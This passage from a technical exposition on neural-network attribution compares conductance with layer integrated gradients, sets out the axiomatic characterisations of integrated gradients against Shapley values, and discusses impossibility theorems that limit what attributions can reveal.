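Each input moves steadily from its baseline value to its actual value, but a hidden unit's activation can rise and fall on the way. Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units $y$ and $z$, where the score is their product:

$$F = y \cdot z, \qquad z = x, \qquad y = \begin{cases} x & \text{for } 0 \le x \le 1,\\ 2 - x & \text{for } 1 \le x \le 2. \end{cases}$$

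As $x$ goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, $y$ rises to 1 and returns to 0, while $z$ rises from 0 to 2. The score is 0 at both ends.

The gradient of the score with respect to $y$ is $z$, which averages ½ while $y$ rises by 1 and 1½ while $y$ falls by 1. These stretches contribute +½ and −1½, so the conductance of $y$ is −1. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $y$, which averages ½ over the whole path, and $z$ rises by 2, so its conductance is +1. The two conductances add up to 0, as completeness requires.

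The −1 is hard to interpret as the importance of $y$ for this output. The unit has the same activation at the input as at the baseline, so resetting it to its baseline value changes nothing. Integrated gradients always assigns zero to an input feature whose value is the same at the baseline and the input, but conductance doesn't guarantee this for hidden units.

We can think of $y$ as a number of shares and $z$ as their price. An investor gradually buys one share while the price rises from 0 to 1, paying ½ in total, and gradually sells it while the price rises from 1 to 2, receiving 1½. The holding is worth 0 at the start and at the end. The −1 for $y$ is the money put in minus the money taken out, and the +1 for $z$ is the gain from the rising price. Both figures depend on the trades made along the way, so neither can be worked out from the final holding. Unlike the investor's trades, which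 really happen, the intermediate inputs exist only because the method requires them.

Lundstrom and colleagues also point out that the activation path may reverse direction, and they argue that attribution theory should therefore allow such paths. Sundararajan and colleagues originally relied on mathematical results for paths along which every feature moves in only one direction.

### A straight line between activations

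A different extension of integrated gradients treats the activations as if they were the inputs of $G$. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, records the layer's activations in both cases, and draws a straight line between the two records:

$$\mathrm{LIG}_j(x) = \big(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\Big(h(x') + \beta\,\big(h(x) - h(x')\big)\Big)\, d\beta.$$

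These scores also add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and a unit that has the same activation at both ends always gets zero. In the last example, $y$ stays at 0 on the straight line, so both $y$ and $z$ get zero.

The straight-line method and conductance agree whenever the score is a weighted sum of the layer's units, because the gradient is then the same on every path. The two-unit network therefore gives 3 and −1 with both methods. They also agree if the layer has only one unit, because completeness then determines its attribution. Otherwise, they can differ if the activation path bends. In a ReLU network, the path bends whenever one unit switches on partway along it while others are already active.

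The straight line avoids the bend, but it can pass through combinations of activations that the network never produces. Halfway along it in the example, $z$ is 1 and $y$ is 0. But the only input that makes $z$ equal to 1 is $x = 1$, which also makes $y$ equal to 1. The zero attribution for $y$ therefore relies on the behaviour of $G$ at a point that no input can reach. Conductance uses only activations that some input produces.

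Dhamdhere and colleagues have a further objection, which is that the straight line can contradict the attributions to the inputs. Their example again computes $x_1 x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, this time with hidden units $y_1 = x_1^2$ and $y_2 = x_2$ and the score $\sqrt{y_1}\,y_2$. Integrated gradients assigns ½ to each input. Since $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$ and $y_2$ only on $x_2$, each unit ought to get the same share as its input. Conductance does assign ½ to each. On the straight line both activations equal $\beta$, and the share of $y_1$ is

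$$\int_0^1 \frac{\beta}{2\sqrt{\beta}}\, d\beta = \frac13,$$

which leaves ⅔ for $y_2$. (The paper prints ⅔ as the share of $y_1$, but the argument needs only that it isn't ½.) Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that every method with a single path chosen without regard to the layers below runs into such a contradiction for some network. They don't prove that conductance is the only way to avoid it, though they consider it the most natural one. Sarpong and Commey see path dependence more generally as a sign that the problem has too few constraints to fix a unique division, and not necessarily as an error.

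Arora and colleagues use another score for language models, in which a neuron's activation moves in a straight line from its value on one text, such as "The parent", to its value on another, such as "The parents". In their formula, only this neuron moves, while the rest of the model runs on the second text. The exact integral equals the drop in the output when the neuron alone is reset to its value on the first text. The score therefore measures the effect of removal, and the scores of different neurons need not add up to the total change in the output.

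### Activation, gradient times activation and internal influence

Before conductance, researchers often judged the importance of a hidden unit by its activation, or by its activation times the gradient of the score. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed a third score, internal influence, which averages the gradient of the score with respect to the unit over a chosen set of inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with the version that averages over the straight path from the baseline:

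$$\mathrm{Inf}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha.$$

This is the conductance formula without the change in the unit's activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues show where the other scores go wrong using three tiny networks, each with a single hidden unit $h$ and a baseline of 0. Two of the examples contain misprints, which are corrected here. The first should have a minimum instead of a maximum, and the second should have an input just above 1 instead of just below it.

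| Network and input | Conductance | Activation | Gradient × activation | Internal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h = 2x$, $F = \min(h, 1)$, at $x = 1$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | ½ |
| $h = x$, $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$, at $x = 1.01$ | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.0099 |
| $h = -x$, $F = h$, at $x = 1$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The first network is saturated at the input, so gradient times activation assigns the unit zero. In the second, the input is just past the ReLU's threshold, and gradient times activation overstates the unit's contribution about a hundredfold, much as gradient times input did for the ReLU with a bias of −10. In the third, the score fell by 1 because the unit fell by 1, but the unit's internal influence is positive.

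A ReLU unit's activation doesn't show whether the unit raises or lowers the model's output. Melander and colleagues extended integrated gradients to the hidden layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and computed the contribution of every channel for 50,000 images. Some highly active units lowered the score of the predicted label. In every layer they examined, the contributions were also concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were, so many active channels had little effect on the prediction.

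The case against internal influence is weaker. When a layer has only one unit, completeness forces that unit's conductance to equal the whole change in the score, so conductance cannot fail these tests. Leino and colleagues reply that there is no reason to require completeness of an influence measure, because influence is how sensitive the output is to a unit, not how much of the output to attribute to it. In the third network, internal influence is correctly +1, because raising $h$ would raise the score, and conductance is correctly −1, as the unit's share of the change from the baseline.

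Leino and colleagues also want a measure to depend only on how the model behaves on the inputs of interest, such as all the pictures of one class. Their general definition allows this because it can average the gradient over just those pictures, without a baseline or a path. Integrated gradients also uses gradients at dimmed photographs, which may be unlike anything in the data.

Internal influence has a different weakness when the aim is to rank units. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. But the unit's activation doubles and its internal influence halves, so ranking units by either measure depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Conductance and gradient times activation stay the same. Shrikumar and colleagues likewise attribute the poor results of internal influence to the fact that it ignores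 the scale of the activations. Experiments are needed to determine how well each score predicts the effect of removing units.

Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation lists most of these scores as separate options, and the straight-line version is available as Captum's `LayerIntegratedGradients`. The names are easy to confuse, but the results can be very different. For the network with the bent path, at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0, the exact values are:

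| Captum option | What it computes | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `LayerConductance` | Total conductance, along the network's own activation path | −1 | 1 |
| `LayerIntegratedGradients` | Integrated gradients on a straight line between activations | 0 | 0 |
| `LayerActivation` | Activation at the input | 0 | 2 |
| `LayerGradientXActivation` | Gradient times activation at the input | 0 | 0 |
| `InternalInfluence` | Average gradient along the input path | 1 | ½ |

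*Alibi*, another software library for explaining models, takes the straight-line approach. When a user chooses a hidden layer, the program first converts both the input and the baseline into that layer's activations, according to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients*. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026), by contrast, uses Captum's conductance to score whole blocks of models that process images and text. Both calculations could be described as "integrated gradients on a hidden layer", so anyone comparing published scores needs to know which path the software used.

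## Which axioms single out integrated gradients

Many paths lead from the baseline to the input, and each gives attributions with the right total, so Sundararajan and colleagues needed another reason to choose the straight one. They proposed axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have, and argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies them all. Later papers closed two gaps in this argument by adding axioms, but these are easier to reject than the original ones.

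### The axioms of 2017

Write $A_i(x, x', F)$ for the attribution to feature $i$ when the function is $F$, the input is $x$ and the baseline is $x'$. Besides completeness, there are five axioms:

- *Sensitivity(a)*: a feature that changes the output by itself gets some attribution. If $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i(x, x', F) \neq 0$.
- *Sensitivity(b)*, or the dummy axiom: a feature that the function ignores gets nothing. If $\partial F/\partial x_i = 0$ everywhere, then $A_i(x, x', F) = 0$.
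- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function have the same attributions. If $F(z) = G(z)$ for every $z$, then $A(x, x', F) = A(x, x', G)$.
- *Linearity*: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions, so $A(x, x', aF + bG) = a\,A(x, x', F) + b\,A(x, x', G)$.
- *Symmetry preservation*: interchangeable features get equal attributions. If swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $F$, and if $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i(x, x', F) = A_j(x, x', F)$.

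The plain gradient fails sensitivity(a) because of saturation. Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, two older methods for images, fail it too, because they pass a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU is on at the input. DeepLIFT avoids this problem by using a baseline, but it fails implementation invariance. In the earlier example, rewriting $x_1 x_2$ as $x_1 \cdot \sqrt{x_2} \cdot \sqrt{x_2}$ raises the share of $x_2$ from ½ to ⅔. Sundararajan and colleagues object that an explanation shouldn't depend on which of two sets of weights for the same function training happens to reach.

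Integrated gradients satisfies all of these axioms wherever the integral exists. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that the integral exists and completeness holds if the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this isn't enough, because the path may run through points where the function has no gradient. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, neither partial derivative exists anywhere on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. They therefore require the function to have bounded steepness and a gradient at almost every point of the path itself.

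Software still returns attributions in such cases, but they can depend on the implementation. Libraries usually take the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be 0, so computing the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ gives attributions of 0 and 1, while computing it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ gives 1 and 0. This may occasionally matter for images, since many networks take the maximum over neighbouring values, and in a uniformly coloured patch those values can stay equal along the whole path.

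Sundararajan and colleagues also say that completeness implies sensitivity(a). Lundstrom and colleagues restrict this claim to methods that give zero attribution to features that haven't changed from the baseline. The restriction is needed because a rule that always attributed the entire change in output to the first feature would be complete, but it would violate sensitivity(a) whenever changing only the second feature changed the output.

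### From cost sharing to the straight path

A path method replaces the straight line with some other route $\gamma(t)$, which starts at the baseline when $t = 0$ and reaches the input when $t = 1$:

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x, x', F) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

All path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that no other methods do, citing Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing.

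In a cost-sharing problem, a bill must be divided among customers who demand amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a service, where $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting all the demands together. Aumann–Shapley pricing, which goes back to a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, increases all demands proportionally from zero and charges each customer, per unit, the average marginal cost of their demand along the way. This is the formula for integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Suppose two customers demand 1 and 3 units, and the cost is the cube of the total demand, so the bill is $4^3 = 64$. When a fraction $\alpha$ of the demand has been met, the marginal cost per unit is $3(4\alpha)^2 = 48\alpha^2$, which averages 16 over the path. The customers therefore pay 16 and 48.

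Lundstrom and colleagues give a short argument for why axioms of this kind lead to gradients. Suppose $F$ and $G$ always have the same slope with respect to feature $i$. Then $F - G$ doesn't depend on this feature, so by sensitivity(b) the feature's attribution for $F - G$ is 0. By linearity, its attributions for $F$ and $G$ must be equal. The attribution to a feature can therefore depend only on the input, the baseline and the function's slope with respect to that feature.

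The last step in the 2017 argument uses symmetry to choose among the paths. Lerma and Lucas illustrate it with the function $x_1 x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where the attribution to $x_1$ is the area under the path and the attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it. The two features are interchangeable, so the areas should be equal, as they are for the diagonal. They are also equal for a path that leaves the diagonal but encloses the same area with it on each side. To rule out such a path, one can construct another symmetric function that changes only while the path is on one side of the diagonal. Along this path, the two features get unequal attributions for that function.

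### Paths that turn back

Friedman's theorem assumes that the cost never falls when a demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. These assumptions make sense for bills, but a network's score can fall as a feature increases, and attributions are often negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show with a small counterexample that the theorem doesn't carry over. The function is $x_1 x_2$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,0)$, but the path takes a detour around the unit square:

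| Stretch of the path | Change in the score | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$ | 0 | neither |
| $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$ | +1 | $x_1$ |
| $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$ | −1 | $x_2$ |

The attributions are 1 and −1, which correctly add up to 0. This method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance. However, its path isn't monotone, because $x_2$ rises and then returns to 0, while a monotone path moves each feature in only one direction. Every monotone path keeps $x_2$ at 0 here and gives both features an attribution of 0, so any average of monotone paths does too. Friedman's theorem covers only such averages, so the four axioms allow more methods than the 2017 paper claimed.

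To repair the theorem, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*. It requires that if $F$ never decreases along any monotone path from $x'$ to $x$, then $A_i(x, x', F) \geq 0$ for every feature. In the counterexample, the score is 0 on every monotone path, so the axiom rules out the attribution of −1.

With this addition, they prove that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. To turn the network into something like a cost function, the proof shifts and mirrors the coordinates so that the baseline is zero and the input is positive, then adds a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. It applies Friedman's theorem to the sum and uses linearity to remove the linear function's contribution. This works for smooth functions. For ReLU networks,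 it also requires that almost none of the paths in the average run along a crease.

The repair restores only the first half of the original argument. It still allows many averages of monotone paths, including the Shapley values discussed below. Lundstrom and colleagues also left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average of paths when paths that turn back are allowed.

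### Why symmetry needs a rule about units

Symmetry preservation applies only to features that have the same value at the input and the same value at the baseline. As Lerma and Lucas observe, it says nothing about the path when the values differ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a curved path that exploits this freedom:

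$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

Features that change by the same amount do so at the same rate along the path, so the method preserves symmetry. From $(0,0)$ to $(1, \tfrac12)$, however, the path is $(t, \tfrac12 t^{1/4})$, so between the endpoints the second feature has completed a larger fraction of its change than the first. For the product $x_1 x_2$, this path gives attributions of 0.4 and 0.1, whereas integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each feature.

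Lerma and Lucas describe their counterexample as artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line. But more practical methods can preserve symmetry too. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) presents a method that adapts the path to the function, and proves that a path preserves symmetry if it keeps interchangeable features equal throughout.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with *affine scale invariance*, an axiom that comes from the literature on cost sharing. It requires the attributions to stay the same when a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. If $T$ is the change of units, then

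$$A(x, x', F) = A\big(T(x),\, T(x'),\, F \circ T^{-1}\big).$$

The curved path fails this test. If we measure $x_2$ in units half as large, the input becomes $(1,1)$ and the function becomes $x_1 x_2 / 2$. Both features now change by the same amount, the path is the diagonal, and the attributions change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each. More generally, a change of units can give any two moving features the same start and end values, so that the symmetry axiom can apply to them. Among methods that use a single monotone path, only integrated gradients satisfies both axioms.

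Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove results that don't assume a path in advance:

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b), symmetric monotonicity (in a version that covers ReLU networks) |
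| All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions | A rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

When the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, *proportionality* requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value, as with the bills of 16 and 48 for demands of 1 and 3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this seems more sensible for money than for machine learning. Few networks depend only on the sum of their inputs, but combined with the other axioms, the rule for these functions determines the attributions for all other functions.

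*Symmetric monotonicity* compares features by their slopes. If the slope of $F$ with respect to feature $i$ is never greater than the slope of $G$ with respect to feature $j$, then

$$\frac{A_i(x, x', F)}{x_i - x'_i} \leq \frac{A_j(x, x', G)}{x_j - x'_j}.$$

In other words, feature $i$ can't earn more per unit of movement than feature $j$. A feature that doesn't move gets 0.

Under the rule for products of powers, a feature's share depends on how many times it occurs as a factor. For example, if the function is $(x_1 - x'_1)^{100}(x_2 - x'_2)$ and both features are 2 above the baseline, the output is $2^{101}$. Integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of this to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$.

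### Shapley values give a different division

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are the best-known alternative that fits the repaired theorem. The calculation starts at the baseline and switches the features to their input values one at a time, crediting each with the resulting change in the output. It does this for every order of the features and averages the results. Each order gives a monotone path along the edges of the box between baseline and input.

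Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley values on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients uses the straight path $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where $x_1$ is always the smaller value. The slope is therefore 1 with respect to $x_1$ and 0 with respect to $x_2$, and the attributions are 1 and 0. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the inputs can change from their baseline values. If $x_1$ changes first, the minimum stays at 0 until $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets the whole increase. In the other order, $x_1$ gets it. Each input therefore has a Shapley value of ½.

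If $x_1$ is the number of engines and $x_2$ is the number of car bodies, their minimum is the number of cars a factory can build. With one engine and three bodies, it can build one car. Integrated gradients credits the engine with the whole car, which makes sense to a manager who wants to know what is limiting production. But if the revenue were being divided between the two suppliers, giving the body maker nothing would be hard to justify, since the car also needs a body. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

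The methods differ because they depend on the function at different inputs. Shapley values with a single baseline depend only on the function's values at the corners of the box, as *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes. At the corners, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ has the same values as $x_1 x_2 / 3$, so the Shapley values are ½ each for both functions. Integrated gradients follows a line through the interior and distinguishes them, giving 1 and 0 for the minimum and ½ each for the product. Shapley values also split $(x_1 - x'_1)^{100}(x_2 - x'_2)$ equally, while integrated gradients does not. The two methods agree on sums of products in which no feature is raised to a power above one.

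*Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists the axioms for each method side by side. Both satisfy sensitivity(b), linearity, affine scale invariance and symmetry. Integrated gradients also satisfies proportionality, while Shapley values satisfy *demand monotonicity*, which says that if the function never decreases in a feature, raising that feature can't lower its attribution. Small examples show what each method gives up:

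- For the cubic bill of 64, the Shapley shares are 19 and 45 instead of 16 and 48. The customers use the same service but pay different prices per unit, which violates proportionality.
- For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 0.99)$, integrated gradients gives 0 to $x_1$ and 0.99 to $x_2$. If $x_2$ rises to 1.01, its attribution drops to 0, although the output has increased. The Shapley values barely change, from 0.495 each to 0.5 each.

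The jump in the second example is a practical drawback of integrated gradients. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that a small change in the input can abruptly change the method's attributions in networks with ReLU or maximum functions.

Integrated gradients takes less computation. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so switching them from baseline to input in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas integrated gradients usually needs at most a few hundred. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that mixtures of baseline and input, such as a photograph with scattered black pixels, are unlike anything in the training data. This argument is weaker than the one about computation, because the dimmed photographs on the straight path may be unusual too.

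Uniqueness theorems also leave open which Shapley method to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers apply the Shapley value to models in several ways, with very different results. Some even give non-zero attributions to features that the model never uses.

A uniqueness theorem shows that anyone who accepts certain axioms must accept a certain method, but it can't show that the axioms suit the question someone is asking. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method, and they point out that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

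### Is completeness worth wanting?

Some critics reject completeness, a premise of the 2022 impossibility theorem. One such dispute took place under *Interpretability*, a blog post by the AI safety group Apollo Research. The post defends integrated gradients as "a decent attribution method" for measuring how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. It repeats the claim that completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance leave only path methods, so its argument also needs non-decreasing positivity.

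Apollo Research then adds an axiom about rotations. A layer's activations form a vector, and one can describe it using any set of perpendicular axes. If one axis points along the vector, that axis should get the entire attribution, because the activations along all other axes are zero. According to a proof sketch in the post, only the straight path always gives this result.

One commenter argued that the slope at the baseline shouldn't matter, that we don't need completeness, and that no sensible method can provide it. Someone replied by asking whether the commenter was also sceptical of Shapley values in ordinary coalition games, which are complete too. They defended completeness as a way of normalising attributions, arguing that numbers without any bound can hardly be called attributions.

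But completeness only fixes the sum of the attributions, so it doesn't bound the individual ones. The function $\sin(K(x_1 - x_2))$ always lies between −1 and 1. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, integrated gradients gives $K$ to the first feature and $-K$ to the second, and $K$ can be as large as we like. The attributions still sum to 0, as completeness requires. The defence in the reply therefore needs a stronger property than completeness.

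Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, propose a stronger condition that forbids such cancellation:

$$\sum_i |A_i(x, x', F)| = |F(x) - F(x')|.$$

They choose a path that avoids steep regions and state a theorem that, among path methods, exactly these paths satisfy the condition. The theorem can't be right in general, because for $F = x_1 - x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$, every path gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their sizes add up to 3, although the output changes by only 1. The opposing contributions here come from the function itself, so a method that hid them would be misleading.

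Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that completeness and sensitivity(b) are too restrictive. If a function depends on only one feature, these two axioms require attributing the whole change in output to that feature. Adding linearity makes the attributions for any smooth function equal the gradient at a chosen point times the distance from the baseline, plus the attributions for a remainder that reflects the function's curvature. They conclude that all such methods resemble gradient times input and may share its faults.

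However, the remainder can account for nearly the whole attribution, as it does in a smooth version of the saturating function, where the gradient at the input is almost 0. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a limit on the remainder's size, but only for methods whose attributions change little when the function's values change little. This includes Shapley values but not integrated gradients. In the sine example, multiplying the sine by a tiny number makes the function almost zero everywhere, but a large enough $K$ still produces huge integrated gradients attributions.

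Another objection under the Apollo post was that setting a feature to its baseline value is faster than integrated gradients. Those who replied agreed that it is for a single connection. But for all the connections between two layers of 1,000 features each, this method takes about a million runs of the network, while integrated gradients with 50 steps takes about 50,000 forward and backward passes.

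The value of completeness seems to depend on the use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it when the score's numeric value matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer may want amounts that add up to the bill. It matters less for finding strong connections. Apollo Research gives it up when summarising a whole dataset, because it takes the root mean square of the attributions for single inputs, and these averages don't add up to the output.

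### Conductance has no uniqueness theorem

Dhamdhere and colleagues say they have no axiomatic result showing that conductance is the only or best way to divide an output among hidden units. They defend it as a natural refinement of integrated gradients that keeps some of its properties besides completeness. If the output is a weighted sum $a h_1 + b h_2$, the conductance of $h_1$ is $a$ times its change in activation, and the conductance of $h_2$ is $b$ times its change. A unit's conductance is 0 if the output doesn't depend on the unit or if the unit's activation doesn't depend on the inputs.

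The repaired theorem for inputs doesn't apply directly to a hidden layer, because conductance can violate non-decreasing positivity there. In the earlier example with the score $y \cdot z$, the activations start at $(0,0)$ and end at $(0,2)$. The score is 0 on every monotone path between these points, so the axiom would forbid negative attributions, yet the conductance of $y$ is −1. A uniqueness theorem for conductance would have to account for the layers below, which determine the activation paths, and allow those paths to turn back.

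## What attributions provably cannot tell

Completeness ensures that attributions account for the change in the output between baseline and input. People often want to use them for something else, such as predicting how the output would respond if a feature rose or fell from its present value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, *PNAS*, January 2024) proves that attributions from any complete and linear method can be no better than random guessing for this purpose. The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that computes Shapley values relative to a distribution of baselines.

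### A test between two kinds of model

Suppose a bank's model has scored a loan application too low, and the applicant wants to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise the score. The applicant sees the attributions but not the model. In one set of possible models, $\mathcal{F}_1$, a higher income raises the score. In another set, $\mathcal{F}_0$, it lowers the score. A test $h$ takes the attributions $A(f)$ and returns the probability of answering "raises". Its quality has two parts:

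$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h\big(A(f)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \Big(1 - h\big(A(f)\big)\Big).$$

Sensitivity is the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable model in $\mathcal{F}_1$, and specificity is the same for $\mathcal{F}_0$. The terms come from diagnostic testing and have nothing to do with the sensitivity axioms. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test based on the attributions can do better:

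$$\mathrm{Sens}(h) + \mathrm{Spec}(h) \leq 1.$$

The proof assumes that the possible models include piecewise-linear functions with enough bends, as ReLU networks do. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. Otherwise the attribution could simply give the result of the change the user is asking about.

### Bending the model away from the input

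A model with one feature is enough to show how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and suppose the question concerns values between 0.9 and 1.1. Here are two possible models:

$$g_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad g_0(x) = \tfrac{11}{9}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{20}{9}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9).$$

| | $x = 0$ | $x = 0.9$ | $x = 1$ | $x = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
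| $g_0$ | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives $x$ an attribution of 1 in both. But near the input, increasing $x$ raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A test that uses only the attribution returns "raises" with the same probability $p$ for both models, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$. Knowing the model's output at the input wouldn't help, since that is also the same for both.

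The construction works for any attribution $a$ and any local slope $s$. The function equals $a$ at the input and has slope $s$ throughout the neighbourhood. A straight line then connects its value at the neighbourhood's left edge, whatever that is, to 0 at the baseline. With SHAP, the attribution is the function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline data, so the construction adjusts the function where those data lie.

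The problem is no easier with several features. A model can be the sum of one such function per feature, and both integrated gradients and SHAP then attribute to each feature the change in its own function. One can therefore choose every attribution and every local slope independently.

### Two false inferences

A positive attribution does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output. In $g_0$ the attribution is positive, but an applicant who raised the feature would lower their score. In the earlier example of $x^2$ with a baseline above the input, the sign was misleading only because the feature had moved downwards. Dividing the attribution by the feature's signed distance from its baseline corrects that mistake, but for $g_0$ the quotient is still 1.

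The other false inference is that a zero attribution means that the model ignores the feature. Take

$$t(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5),$$

which rises to 0.5 and returns to 0 at $x = 1$. Between 0 and 1, the attribution is 0, although $x$ is the model's only input and raising it further would lower the output. Sensitivity(b) guarantees only that ignored features get zero, and the converse doesn't follow. This matters for people who check whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. A zero might reassure them wrongly.

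No complete attribution method can always give zero to locally irrelevant features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove this with a model that outputs 1 if $x_1 \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose $x_1$ is well below 0 at the baseline and well above 0 at the input. Small changes to the input then leave the output unchanged, so every feature is locally irrelevant and would have to get zero. But completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

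Averaging over many inputs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Scientists often rank features by their average absolute SHAP value over a dataset and discard those near zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function on data arranged in a ring where the first feature has a SHAP value of zero at every data point, even though the function clearly depends on it. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on mixtures of features from different data points. These mixtures may lie off the ring, and the function's values there bring the first feature's SHAP values to zero.

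Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values, so that the average includes points that combine values from different rows. They prove that a feature can safely be removed if its SHAP value is zero at all these points, and that a small average limits the effect of removing it. The second guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, however poorly it approximates the exact values.

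For integrated gradients, attributions at several points on the path also reveal more than a single attribution does. Stop the path at a fraction $t$ of the way to the input, and call the attribution up to that point $A_i(t)$. For a smooth function,

$$\frac{dA_i}{dt} = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big).$$

If a feature changes along the path and its attribution is zero at every point, its slope must be zero throughout. At $t = 1$, the formula gives the slope at the input, which is what the applicant wanted to know. The usual calculation computes this slope in its last step and then averages it with the slopes from the earlier steps.

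### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem is about worst-case models, but wrong signs can also be common for a function as simple as $x^n - x$. With the baseline at 0 and the input drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, the attribution is $x^n - x$, which is always negative. But the slope, $nx^{n-1} - 1$, is positive once $x$ exceeds $n^{-1/(n-1)}$. For $n = 2$ that threshold is ½, so the attribution has the wrong sign for half of the inputs. The share falls to 42% for $n = 3$, 26% for $n = 8$ and 15% for $n = 20$.

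Bilodeau and colleagues also tested integrated gradients and SHAP on networks trained on tabular and image data. Both methods often did little better than random guessing at recourse, which means finding how to change an input to get a better result, and at detecting spurious features. These tasks correspond roughly to the two false inferences.

The comparison also included plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around the input). None of these methods is complete, so the theorem leaves open whether they do better. A nonzero gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change to the input, but the function can reverse direction over a larger neighbourhood.

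### What smoothness makes possible

A worst-case theorem needs only one pair of models on which each test fails. It doesn't show that training tends to produce models like $g_0$, and the results on trained networks depend on the data and the questions. The attribution of 1 is still correct for both $g_1$ and $g_0$ as a share of the change from the baseline. It remains an open question which properties of trained networks, if any, would make local inferences reliable.

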